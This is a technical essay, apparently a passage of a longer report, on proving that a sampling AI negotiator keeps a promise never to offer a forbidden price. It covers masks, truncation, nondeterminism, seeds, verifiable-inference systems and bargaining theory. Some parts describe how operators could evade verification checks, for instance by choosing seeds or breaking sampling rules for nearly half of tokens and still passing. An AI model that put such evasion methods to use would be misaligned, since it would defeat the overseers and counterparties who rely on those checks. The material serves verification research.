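For the first request, the bound rises by a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup> between the lowest and highest temperatures, though it dips slightly at the end. For the second, it rises and falls, and the bound at 0.4 is 74 times the one at 1.0. Each bound is sound at its own temperature, but the bounds needn't rise and fall with the true probability. With a fixed search budget, changing the temperature changes which branches the program explores, so different runs can find different harmful replies. The true probability might also be higher at 0.4, since it need not increase with temperature. An engineer could get more comparable bounds without further searching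 by pooling the replies from all the runs and recomputing their probabilities at each temperature.

Studies that count sampled answers mostly find more failures at higher temperatures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the failure rate across all prompts rose with every increase in temperature, and harmful responses occurred at every temperature tested. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switches between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. With exact greedy decoding, the model would never switch, so something other than random sampling must have varied at temperature 0.

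The pattern doesn't hold for every model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Temperature may have barely affected the Mistral-based models' answers, or increases in harmfulness on some prompts may have cancelled decreases on others.

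Ordinary accuracy tests can't show how temperature affects rare actions. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 arithmetic problems. The two models trained to follow instructions had accuracies of about 30% and 12%, which hardly changed between greedy decoding and temperature 1.0. Each model gave 960 answers at each sampled temperature, so a forbidden answer with the seller's probability of 0.00077 would have appeared less than once on average. At temperature 0.5, where the seller's bound is nearly a thousand times lower, it almost certainly wouldn't have appeared at all.

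## Can the forbidden probability be made exactly zero?

Softmax gives every offer a nonzero probability, but the operator can mask the forbidden offer, have the program sample from only the most likely offers, or have it always take the most likely one. If one of these changes makes the per-step bound δ exactly zero, the product bound is also zero for any number of offers.

### Masking the forbidden offer

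A mask replaces the logit of each forbidden action with minus infinity just before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the forbidden action gets no probability and the permitted actions keep their relative probabilities. In the seller's worst case, the probability of offering 100 rises from 84.31% to 84.38%. The zero holds at every input, even outside the agreed domain, and requires no proof about the weights. The engineer still has to prove that the code applies the mask before every draw and that at least one permitted action always remains.

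Masking can fail when it leaves no permitted action. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a paper on a research environment based on a strategy game, masks invalid moves by setting their logits to -10<sup>8</sup> instead of minus infinity. This makes little difference as long as some action is unmasked, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential of anything below about -104 to zero. But if conflicting rules mask all four of the seller's offers, every logit is -10<sup>8</sup>, and softmax gives each offer, including 80, a probability of 25%. With minus infinity, softmax has no valid result, which is safer if the program then stops.

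Masks also affect training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, while penalising agents for invalid actions sometimes left them struggling to find even a first reward. Under the standard method, a masked action's logit gets no training signal, so training never directly pushes it down. A seller trained with the mask might therefore offer 80 often if someone removed it. The paper found that agents still behaved usefully without the mask, but this doesn't show that a seller would keep its promise.

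### Masks for text

When a seller writes its offers in tokens, the mask has to change as the text grows. Grammar-constrained decoding tracks the text so far and masks every token that can't lead to a string the grammar allows. If the grammar allows only whole numbers from 85 to 999, the seller may write "80", because it could still become "800", but it can't stop there. The engineer has to prove that every string the grammar accepts is a permitted offer, and a program can check this without running the network.

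Masking one token at a time can distort the probabilities of the remaining offers. In the earlier search tree, the reply "80" had a probability of 0.6% and "800" had 0.1%. Under this grammar, a seller that has written "80" must add another digit, so about 0.7% of its offers fall between 800 and 809. To avoid this, the operator can let the seller finish its reply, discard it if it is forbidden, and draw a new one. The probability of "800" then stays at about 0.1%.

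In free text, a mask blocks only the wordings on its list and can make the others more likely. Suppose that after "I could go as low as", the model gives "80" a probability of 60%, "90" 35% and "eighty" 5%. Masking "80" raises the probability of "eighty" to 12.5%.

### Discarding unlikely offers

Many operators already remove unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest logits. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, taking only as many as it needs for their total probability to reach p. The sampling procedure in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. Truncation is therefore a mask that depends on the network's logits, so the engineer again has to prove a property of the weights to show that the mask always removes the forbidden token.

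For top-k sampling, the proof must show that at least k other actions rank above the forbidden one at every input. The seller's forbidden offer of 80 always ranks last of four, so top-3 sampling gives it zero probability throughout the domain. For top-p sampling, the proof must show that the actions ranked above the forbidden one always have a total probability of at least p. At temperature 1, the seller's three permitted offers always have a total probability of at least 0.99923, so a p of 0.999 rules out the offer of 80, but with a p of 0.9995 it can still be sampled at the worst input.

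Truncation doesn't always remove a forbidden token that has a small probability. In the earlier example, the forbidden token has a probability of 0.1% but is more likely than any of the 50,000 equally likely permitted tokens, so no truncation removes it. Top-10 sampling keeps it and nine permitted tokens with a combined probability of 0.018%, which raises the forbidden token's probability to 85%.

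The order of truncation and temperature also matters. Karvonen and colleagues' procedure truncates before it applies the temperature, so the temperature doesn't affect which tokens are removed. If a program applies the temperature first, the seller's 80 can have a probability of 1.9% at temperature 2, and truncating with a p of 0.99 no longer removes it.

### Always taking the top offer

Under greedy decoding, the engineer only has to prove that the highest permitted logit exceeds every forbidden one at every input. In exact arithmetic, any positive margin is enough for any number of offers, so the seller's margin of 7 is sufficient. With sampling, that margin would be too small for even twenty offers, which require 7.6.

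A greedy seller is also predictable, so a buyer who knows its weights can work out the best bid without contacting it. The greedy seller also never makes its less likely permitted offers. In the worst case for the bound, a seller that masks 80 and samples the rest offers 102 on average, while the greedy seller always offers 100. Masking keeps the randomness among permitted offers, so greedy decoding has little advantage for a seller with four prices beyond letting an outsider check it without knowing any random numbers.

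### When the sampler changes

All these guarantees depend on code outside the network. A buyer can use the weights to recompute every logit, but not to check whether the operator applies the mask. The operator can remove the mask by editing one line, without retraining. A proved bound on the unmasked network is therefore still useful as a second defence. If the mask fails on one offer in a hundred and the bound of 0.00077 still holds, the average risk per offer is at most 0.0000077.

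Samplers can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the replies of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. It attributes the problems to these bugs alone, so the weights weren't at fault. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Another bug, in the code that selects the likeliest tokens, sometimes excluded the most likely one. Karvonen and colleagues note that such problems went undetected for weeks.

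The table below shows what would happen to the seller at temperature 1 if a similar fault removed its top offer, 100, before the rest of the sampling procedure ran.

| Sampling method | Highest probability of an 80, as designed | With 100 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 0.00077 | 0.0049 |
| Top-3 | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Top-p, p = 0.999 | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
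| Mask on 80 | 0 | 0 |

Without the 100, the offer of 80 moves up to third place and top-3 sampling keeps it. The proof about the weights is still correct, but it no longer applies to the program that makes the offers. A fault that raised the logit of 80 itself could make every method in the table fail except a mask applied afterwards.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) - 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> - 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported this effect in a large model, Qwen3-235B. Given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued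 with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The replies differed mainly because the server's workload varied. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the program adds numbers. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fixed-order method took 42 seconds after some optimisation, compared with 26 for the standard software. Changing batch sizes may also explain why models in *The Instability of Safety* sometimes switched between refusing and complying at temperature 0.

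Rounding affects a greedy seller only when two logits are nearly tied. If it moves each logit by at most η, any margin above 2η is safe, and the seller's margin of 7 is well above that. But a seller with a proved margin of 0.00001 might offer 80 when other customers' requests change the batch size, and with it the rounding.

Other developers have also reduced this variation. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, store the weights in 16-bit precision but do all calculations in 32-bit. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose results matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Logits still differed by about 10<sup>-7</sup> between an H100 and the older A100.

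### The resolution of random numbers

A computer can only pick a point on a segment from a finite set. If it picks from 2<sup>24</sup> equally spaced points, the smallest positive probability an action can have is about 6 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. An action with a softmax probability of 10<sup>-12</sup> will usually have no point in its piece of the segment, in which case it can never occur. If a point does fall there, the action's actual probability is about 60,000 times its softmax probability.

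*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines a sampler that uses only whole numbers, so its rounding is easy to calculate. At temperature 1, each token's weight is 4,096 × exp(its logit − the top logit), rounded to the nearest whole number, so the top token's weight is 4,096. The sampler picks tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights for the seller's worst case are as follows.

| Offer | Before rounding | After rounding |
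|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 110 | 554.3 | 554 |
| 120 | 203.9 | 204 |
| 80 | 3.7 | 4 |

The probability of an 80 is therefore 4/4,858, or 0.00082, and the proved limit of 0.00077 is false for this sampler.

At lower temperatures, rounding helps the seller keep its promise. A token's weight rounds to zero if its logit is more than about 9.01T below the top one. With a proved margin of 7, the seller can therefore never offer 80 at any temperature up to 0.77. The earlier result that a seller with bounded logits eventually breaks its promise holds for exact softmax but not for this sampler.

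### Choosing the seed

An operator who can choose the seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random generator, can try several seeds and keep the most convenient offer. *EigenAI* records the seed and the sampling settings in a receipt, so others can repeat the draw. But a receipt alone can't show whether the operator tried other seeds first.

In Solberg's system, the client sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with its request. The program computes the seed by hashing the nonce with the prompt, the sampling settings and a commitment to the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and a commitment is a published fingerprint that ties the operator to one set of weights. The server can't choose the seed, but Solberg notes that it could refuse requests until a nonce gives a favorable result. Clients can respond by counting refusals.

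This design guards against a dishonest server, but a seller also needs protection from the buyer. A buyer with the weights could calculate the seller's offer for many nonces and send one that produces an offer of 80. With the sampler above, finding such a nonce would take about 1,200 tries on average at the worst input.

To prevent this, the operator can choose a secret number and publish its hash before the buyer sends a nonce. The program computes the seed from both numbers, so neither side can control it. After the negotiation, the operator reveals the secret so that others can check the draws. The seed matters less if the seller has a working mask, because then no seed can produce an 80.

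### Proving that the stated model made the offer

The buyer still has to know that the operator used the stated weights and sampler. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a reply came from a committed model without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving a reply takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it.

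That speed comes from proving 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the rate for a single request is about 17 tokens per second, and that requests can't exceed 1,024 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Solberg explains that, by default, a proof covers one token and shows that it is the greedy choice. This could support a promise from a seller that always makes the greedy choice, but not from one that samples. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

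Solberg's system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including the random draws and the decision to stop. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The random draws add no measurable time. The theoretical chance of accepting a false proof is about 2<sup>-103</sup> per attempt. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

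Sable also proves a whole-number version of the model, whose greedy token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. An engineer who proves limits on the original model's logits would have to prove them again for this version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this mismatch by checking random samples of the calculations the server actually performed. It commits the operator to a sampling rule and to any masks. With the default settings, however, the operator can break the sampling rule for just under half the tokens and still pass. Lowering this threshold to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times the resources, and is still far too lenient for a seller, because a single forbidden price token in a 4,000-token negotiation would be only 0.025% of the total.

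*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a test that needs less computation. It commits to the network's internal values, then opens only those along a chosen path. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system, zkLLM. The test provides no direct evidence about calculations off that path.

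### Repeating the draw

A checker who has the weights can repeat the draw instead of using cryptographic proofs. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, does this for samplers that add random noise to each logit and pick the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as softmax. At temperature 1, the seller's 80 can beat 100 only if its noise is at least 7 higher. The checker uses the shared seed to generate the same noise, finds the token with the highest total, and measures how far below it the provider's token scored.

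In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, a provider that had secretly compressed its weights to 4 bits scored worse than an honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect in a second model when the honest results came from different types of GPU.

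Checks that compare only the network's internal activations can't detect these sampling changes, because a provider could write any text, run the model on it and report the genuine activations.

Token-DiFR averages its scores over many tokens, so one forbidden offer could go unnoticed among thousands of honest tokens. For a promise about one action, a checker should examine every 80 individually. Rounding can explain a swap between two nearly tied tokens, but not an offer that the mask should have removed.

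## How small must the probability be for the commitment to work?

A promise that can fail is still a definite promise if it states the probability. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, define a commitment by a set of target states Φ, a time and a minimum probability p. With H for the time and $S_H$ for the state at that time, the agent must follow a policy for which

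$$P(S_H\in\Phi\mid\text{environment }k)\;\ge\;p$$

in every environment k that it might be facing. For a seller that makes twenty offers, Φ contains the states in which it has never offered 80, H is 20, and p is 0.984, which follows from the product bound of 1.5%. Each kind of buyer is a different environment, and the seller doesn't know at the start which one it faces.

### Judging the policy instead of the outcome

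Under this definition, an agent keeps its commitment by following a suitable policy, whatever happens. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Singh (2015) defend this view against older definitions in formal logic, in which an agent promises to bring about a state and may give up if it believes that state is out of reach. They ask what an agent under those older definitions should do when every available action has some chance of putting the state out of reach, as is always the case for a softmax seller.

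One of their examples is a robot that opens a gate with a switch that works 70% of the time. Suppose it promises to open the gate within three tries with probability at least 0.95. Three tries succeed with probability 0.973, so the robot keeps its promise if it tries three times and fails, but breaks it if it planned to try only once, even if the gate opens. Similarly, an operator who promises the seller's δ of 0.00077 and then raises the temperature to 2 breaks the promise at once, although a negotiation of twenty offers would still have at least a 69% chance of including no offer of 80.

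The operator also has to fix the policy in advance. Suppose buyers come in two equally common kinds and the operator has promised an average risk of at most 1%. A policy with a 2% risk for the first kind and none for the second meets the promise, and so does a policy with those risks swapped. If the operator waits to see which kind of buyer arrives and then picks the policy that is risky for that kind, the risk is 2% every time. The seller's bound prevents this because it holds for each buyer separately.

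A promise about the whole horizon also doesn't limit what the policy does after its first violation. Once the seller has offered 80, no later offer can bring the state back into Φ, so a policy that then offers 80 every time has the same p as one that goes back to 100. The per-step bound does limit these later offers if it applies to histories in which the seller has already offered 80.

### What one forbidden offer proves

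An offer of 80 doesn't prove to the buyer that the operator lied, because "at most 0.00077" allows an occasional 80. How strongly it suggests a lie depends on how improbable the offer would be if the claim were true. Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator is secretly running a careless seller, which offers 80 one time in ten. If the honest seller offers 80 exactly as often as its limit allows, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the seller is the careless one.

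| What the buyer sees | Promised δ of 0.00077 | Promised δ of 8.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| An 80 on the first offer | 57% | 99.9% |
| One 80 in twenty offers | 15% | 99.4% |
| Two 80s in twenty offers | 96% | over 99.99% |

A single 80 in twenty offers is weaker evidence of carelessness than an 80 on the first offer, because a careless seller would probably have produced more than one. If the honest seller's risk is below its limit, every figure in the table is higher.

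An arbitrator also has to know how many negotiations took place. If 1,000 buyers each receive twenty offers from an honest operator, about 15 of them could complain of an event that had only a 1.5% probability. Thirty forbidden offers would be strong evidence against the operator, since an honest one would produce that many in fewer than one in 1,000 such deployments. With the smaller δ, the probability of even one forbidden offer among all the buyers would be at most 1.6%.

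### When waiting for a leak pays

Durfee and Singh study commitments that help the recipient. In *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021), the value of such a commitment to the recipient never falls as p, the probability that it is kept, rises, and the graph of that value consists of straight segments that get steeper. Suppose a user gains 10 if she relies on an agent's analysis and it arrives, nothing if she relies on it and it doesn't, and 6 if she does the work herself. Relying on the agent is worth 10p, so the promise changes her plans only when p is above 0.6, and she gains nothing if p rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

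The seller's promise also has a threshold, but this buyer would welcome a breach. The operator gains from the promise only if the buyer gives up hope of an offer of 80 and accepts 100. The probability of such an offer must therefore be too small to make waiting worthwhile.

Suppose the seller's offer of 100 stays open while it draws a fresh offer each round. The buyer gains s by accepting the standing offer and b by accepting a forbidden one, and values a gain in the next round at β times the same gain now. A buyer who waits one round and then accepts the best offer available expects β(δb + (1 - δ)s). This is more than s if

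$$\delta\;>\;\frac{s(1-\beta)}{\beta(b-s)}.$$

Holding out until an 80 arrives, however long that takes, has the same threshold. The value of holding out, W, satisfies W = β(δb + (1 - δ)W), and solving for W shows that W exceeds s under exactly the same condition.

A buyer who values the goods at 105 gains 5 from the standing offer and 25 from an 80.

| β | Threshold for δ | Approximate logit margin needed at temperature 1 |
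|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 6.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.00025 | 8.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.000025 | 10.6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00000025 | 15.2 |

The seller's bound of 0.00077 is low enough for the first buyer. Even if the risk is at its limit in every round, holding out is worth only 1.8 to that buyer, compared with 5 for accepting 100. At the same limit, holding out is worth 10.9 to the second buyer, more than twice as much as accepting, so the bound doesn't rule out waiting. The true risk may be lower, but the proof doesn't show that it is below 0.00025, the second buyer's threshold. Lowering the temperature to 0.85 would bring the bound down to 0.00024.

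The threshold doesn't depend on the number of rounds. An offer of 80 could be almost certain to appear at some point over 10,000 rounds, as the product bound allows, and the first buyer would still be right not to wait for it. The buyer's choice depends on the risk in one round compared with the cost of waiting one round, so fast negotiations are the hardest to protect. If the only cost of waiting is interest at 5% a year, the threshold is about 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> with one offer a day and 4 × 10<sup>-10</sup> with one offer a second.

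The threshold also falls when the standing offer is worth less to the buyer. A buyer who values the goods at 101 gains 1 by buying at 100, and even with a β of 0.99 the threshold is 0.0005, which is below the seller's bound. A buyer who values them at 95 would never pay 100 and loses nothing by waiting, so no positive δ is small enough. In that case the operator might sell below cost, though it doesn't lose a sale at 100.

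### A threat made once

The threshold is low because refusing the standing offer costs the buyer so little. Suppose instead that the seller ends the negotiation with probability w whenever the buyer refuses and no 80 appears. Waiting then pays if

$$\delta\;>\;\frac{s\,(1-\beta(1-w))}{\beta\,(b-(1-w)s)}.$$

For the buyer who values the goods at 105 and has a β of 0.999, this gives the following thresholds.

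| Chance that the seller walks away | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00025 |
| 1% | 0.0027 |
| 10% | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The last row is a one-shot threat, "100 or no deal". It deters the buyer even if the seller fails to carry it out almost one time in five, because a buyer who tests it will probably lose the whole gain of 5. A promise that the buyer can test every round at almost no cost has to be about 800 times as reliable. A walk-away chance of about 0.2% would make the seller's current δ adequate for this buyer. But the buyer also has to believe in that chance, and the operator loses some sales to buyers who hesitate for other reasons.

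### Fallible commitments in bargaining theory

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) started the study of commitment as a bargaining tactic. A union leader who has promised the members $2 an hour can't easily accept less, and an employer who knows this may concede. Vincent Crawford modelled the idea formally in 1982. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), both sides in his model make aggressive, incompatible demands if each side's attempt to commit has a low enough chance of success.

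*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models a negotiation in which each side can commit at a small cost. If attempts to commit never fail, the model has three possible outcomes, and in two of them one side gets everything. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, the only outcome is one in which the two sides come into conflict with probability q<sup>2</sup>, which is 81% when q is 0.9. Each side takes an extreme position, hoping that the other's commitment will fail. A small chance of failure can therefore cause deadlock when both sides commit, although it barely weakens a threat made by one side.

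In these models a commitment either holds or fails once, before the parties start bargaining. The seller's promise is more like those in *Tough Negotiations* (2014), also by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which a commitment can lapse at any time. Both sides start with incompatible demands and wait, and they agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. For a single buyer who takes the first 80, the waiting threshold is the same whether the seller's promise has lapsed for good or the 80 was a stray draw. The difference matters to the operator, because after a permanent lapse every later buyer gets an 80 too.

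*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) casts doubt on whether the seller should make this kind of promise at all. In its model, the proposer can commit to keeping at least a chosen share, and the responder can commit to rejecting anything below a share of its own choosing. Commitments last one round and have a small cost. The proposer does best by not committing, while the responder commits and takes all the surplus. But both sides choose simultaneously, so the proposer's commitment can't influence the responder's choice. A seller that publishes its promise first can influence the buyer, provided the buyer believes it.

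People exploit commitments less than theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs divided 12 euros, and the proposer got 2 euros if the pair failed to agree. A responder with the sole power to commit could have demanded 10 euros, but responders typically asked for about half. The waiting threshold likewise applies to a buyer who cares only about money, and an actual buyer might accept 100 sooner or refuse it out of resentment.

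A leak can also cost the seller more than the discount on one sale. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two parties who bargain again every period, with the last division they reached as the default for the next. If one sale at 80 set the price of all later sales to a buyer with a discount factor β of 0.99, it would be worth 2,000 to that buyer, rather than the 20 saved on a single sale.

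Financial penalties help only indirectly. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a party's power to commit comes from the cost of conceding. A fine for each 80 would give the operator a reason to train a better network, but wouldn't change how a network that is already running samples its actions.

### Committing to a mixture on purpose

The seller's 80 is a leak that the operator would remove if doing so had no downside. In other situations, randomness is the point of the commitment. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a game in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

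| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and both get 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still the follower's best reply, and the leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average.

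This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the draw. A follower who saw that the draw was Up would play Left. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in a two-player game, the best mixed commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move version. The result does not hold with three or more players.

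A softmax policy can carry out such a commitment, and the proof must again put an upper bound on a probability, this time showing that Up has a probability of at most one half. The best mixture lies right at that bound, so a loose proof reduces what the leader gets. If a verifier's lower bound on the logit of Down minus the logit of Up is 0.5 too low, the engineer has to train the policy to have a true difference of 0.5 for the proof to succeed. Down then has a probability of 62%, and the leader gets 2.38 instead of almost 2.5.

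### What the other side can learn from play

Mixed commitments are hard to check by watching. An 80 from the seller is at least suspicious, but the leader has said it will play both Up and Down, so neither move is suspicious by itself. It takes about 6,800 observed plays to tell a leader who plays Down 51% of the time from one who plays it 49% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of error. The leader has a reason to cheat, because every switch from Down to Up gains it 1 if the follower doesn't notice.

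Even an honest leader does worse when the follower has seen only a few plays. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, model a follower who watches N independent plays and responds as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. In one of their games, the ideal commitment is worth 0.5 to the leader if the follower knows it exactly, but about zero if the follower has to estimate it, however large N is. The ideal mixture makes the follower indifferent between two replies, so about half the time the estimate leads the follower to choose the reply that is worse for the leader. They prove that a loss of this kind persists for any number of observations in games where the leader has two actions, the ideal commitment is mixed, and the leader's payoff jumps at that mixture.

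Muthukumar and Sahai propose moving the commitment slightly away from the boundary. In Conitzer's game, suppose the follower has seen 100 plays. A leader who plays Down 51% of the time has a 38% chance of appearing to play it less than half the time, and gets 1.73 on average, less than the 2 from always playing Down. A leader who plays Down 60% of the time gets 2.37 on average. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that, under mild conditions on the game and with a suitable shift, the loss compared with the ideal payoff tends to zero as the follower sees more plays. They also show that a leader can gain only a limited amount by exploiting the follower's uncertainty, and that this gain also shrinks with more plays.

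Noise can undermine even a commitment to a single action. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell analysed a follower who has a small chance of misperceiving the leader's move. Suppose the follower in Conitzer's game is certain that the leader has chosen Down. If the follower then sees Up, they will attribute it to error and still play Right. But a leader who expects this will play Up and get 3. Therefore, however small the chance of error, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one from the simultaneous game, in which both get 1.

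Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that equilibria in which the players randomise can preserve almost all the value of commitment. When the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time in this game, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays Up 1% of the time. A follower who sees Up can't tell whether the leader played Up or Down, and plays Right just under half the time. The leader then gains nothing by switching, and gets about 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

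### What access to the weights adds

A follower with the leader's weights can compute the mixture instead of estimating it from thousands of plays. In the seller example, a buyer who relied on play alone would have to see about 12,000 offers without an 80 to conclude with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 0.00025. A proof from the weights also avoids Bagwell's problem, because the buyer examines the policy itself instead of a noisy signal of it. The buyer still needs proof that the operator runs those weights and samples actions from the policy honestly.

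But access to the weights can also weaken the seller's position. A buyer who has seen 100 offers, none of them 80, might assume that the seller never offers 80, and accept 100. With the weights, the same buyer can calculate that the probability of an 80 is, say, 0.00077 in every round and, with a β of 0.999, decide to wait. An operator who publishes the weights to make the promise credible should first bring this probability below the threshold of the most patient buyer it expects to meet.
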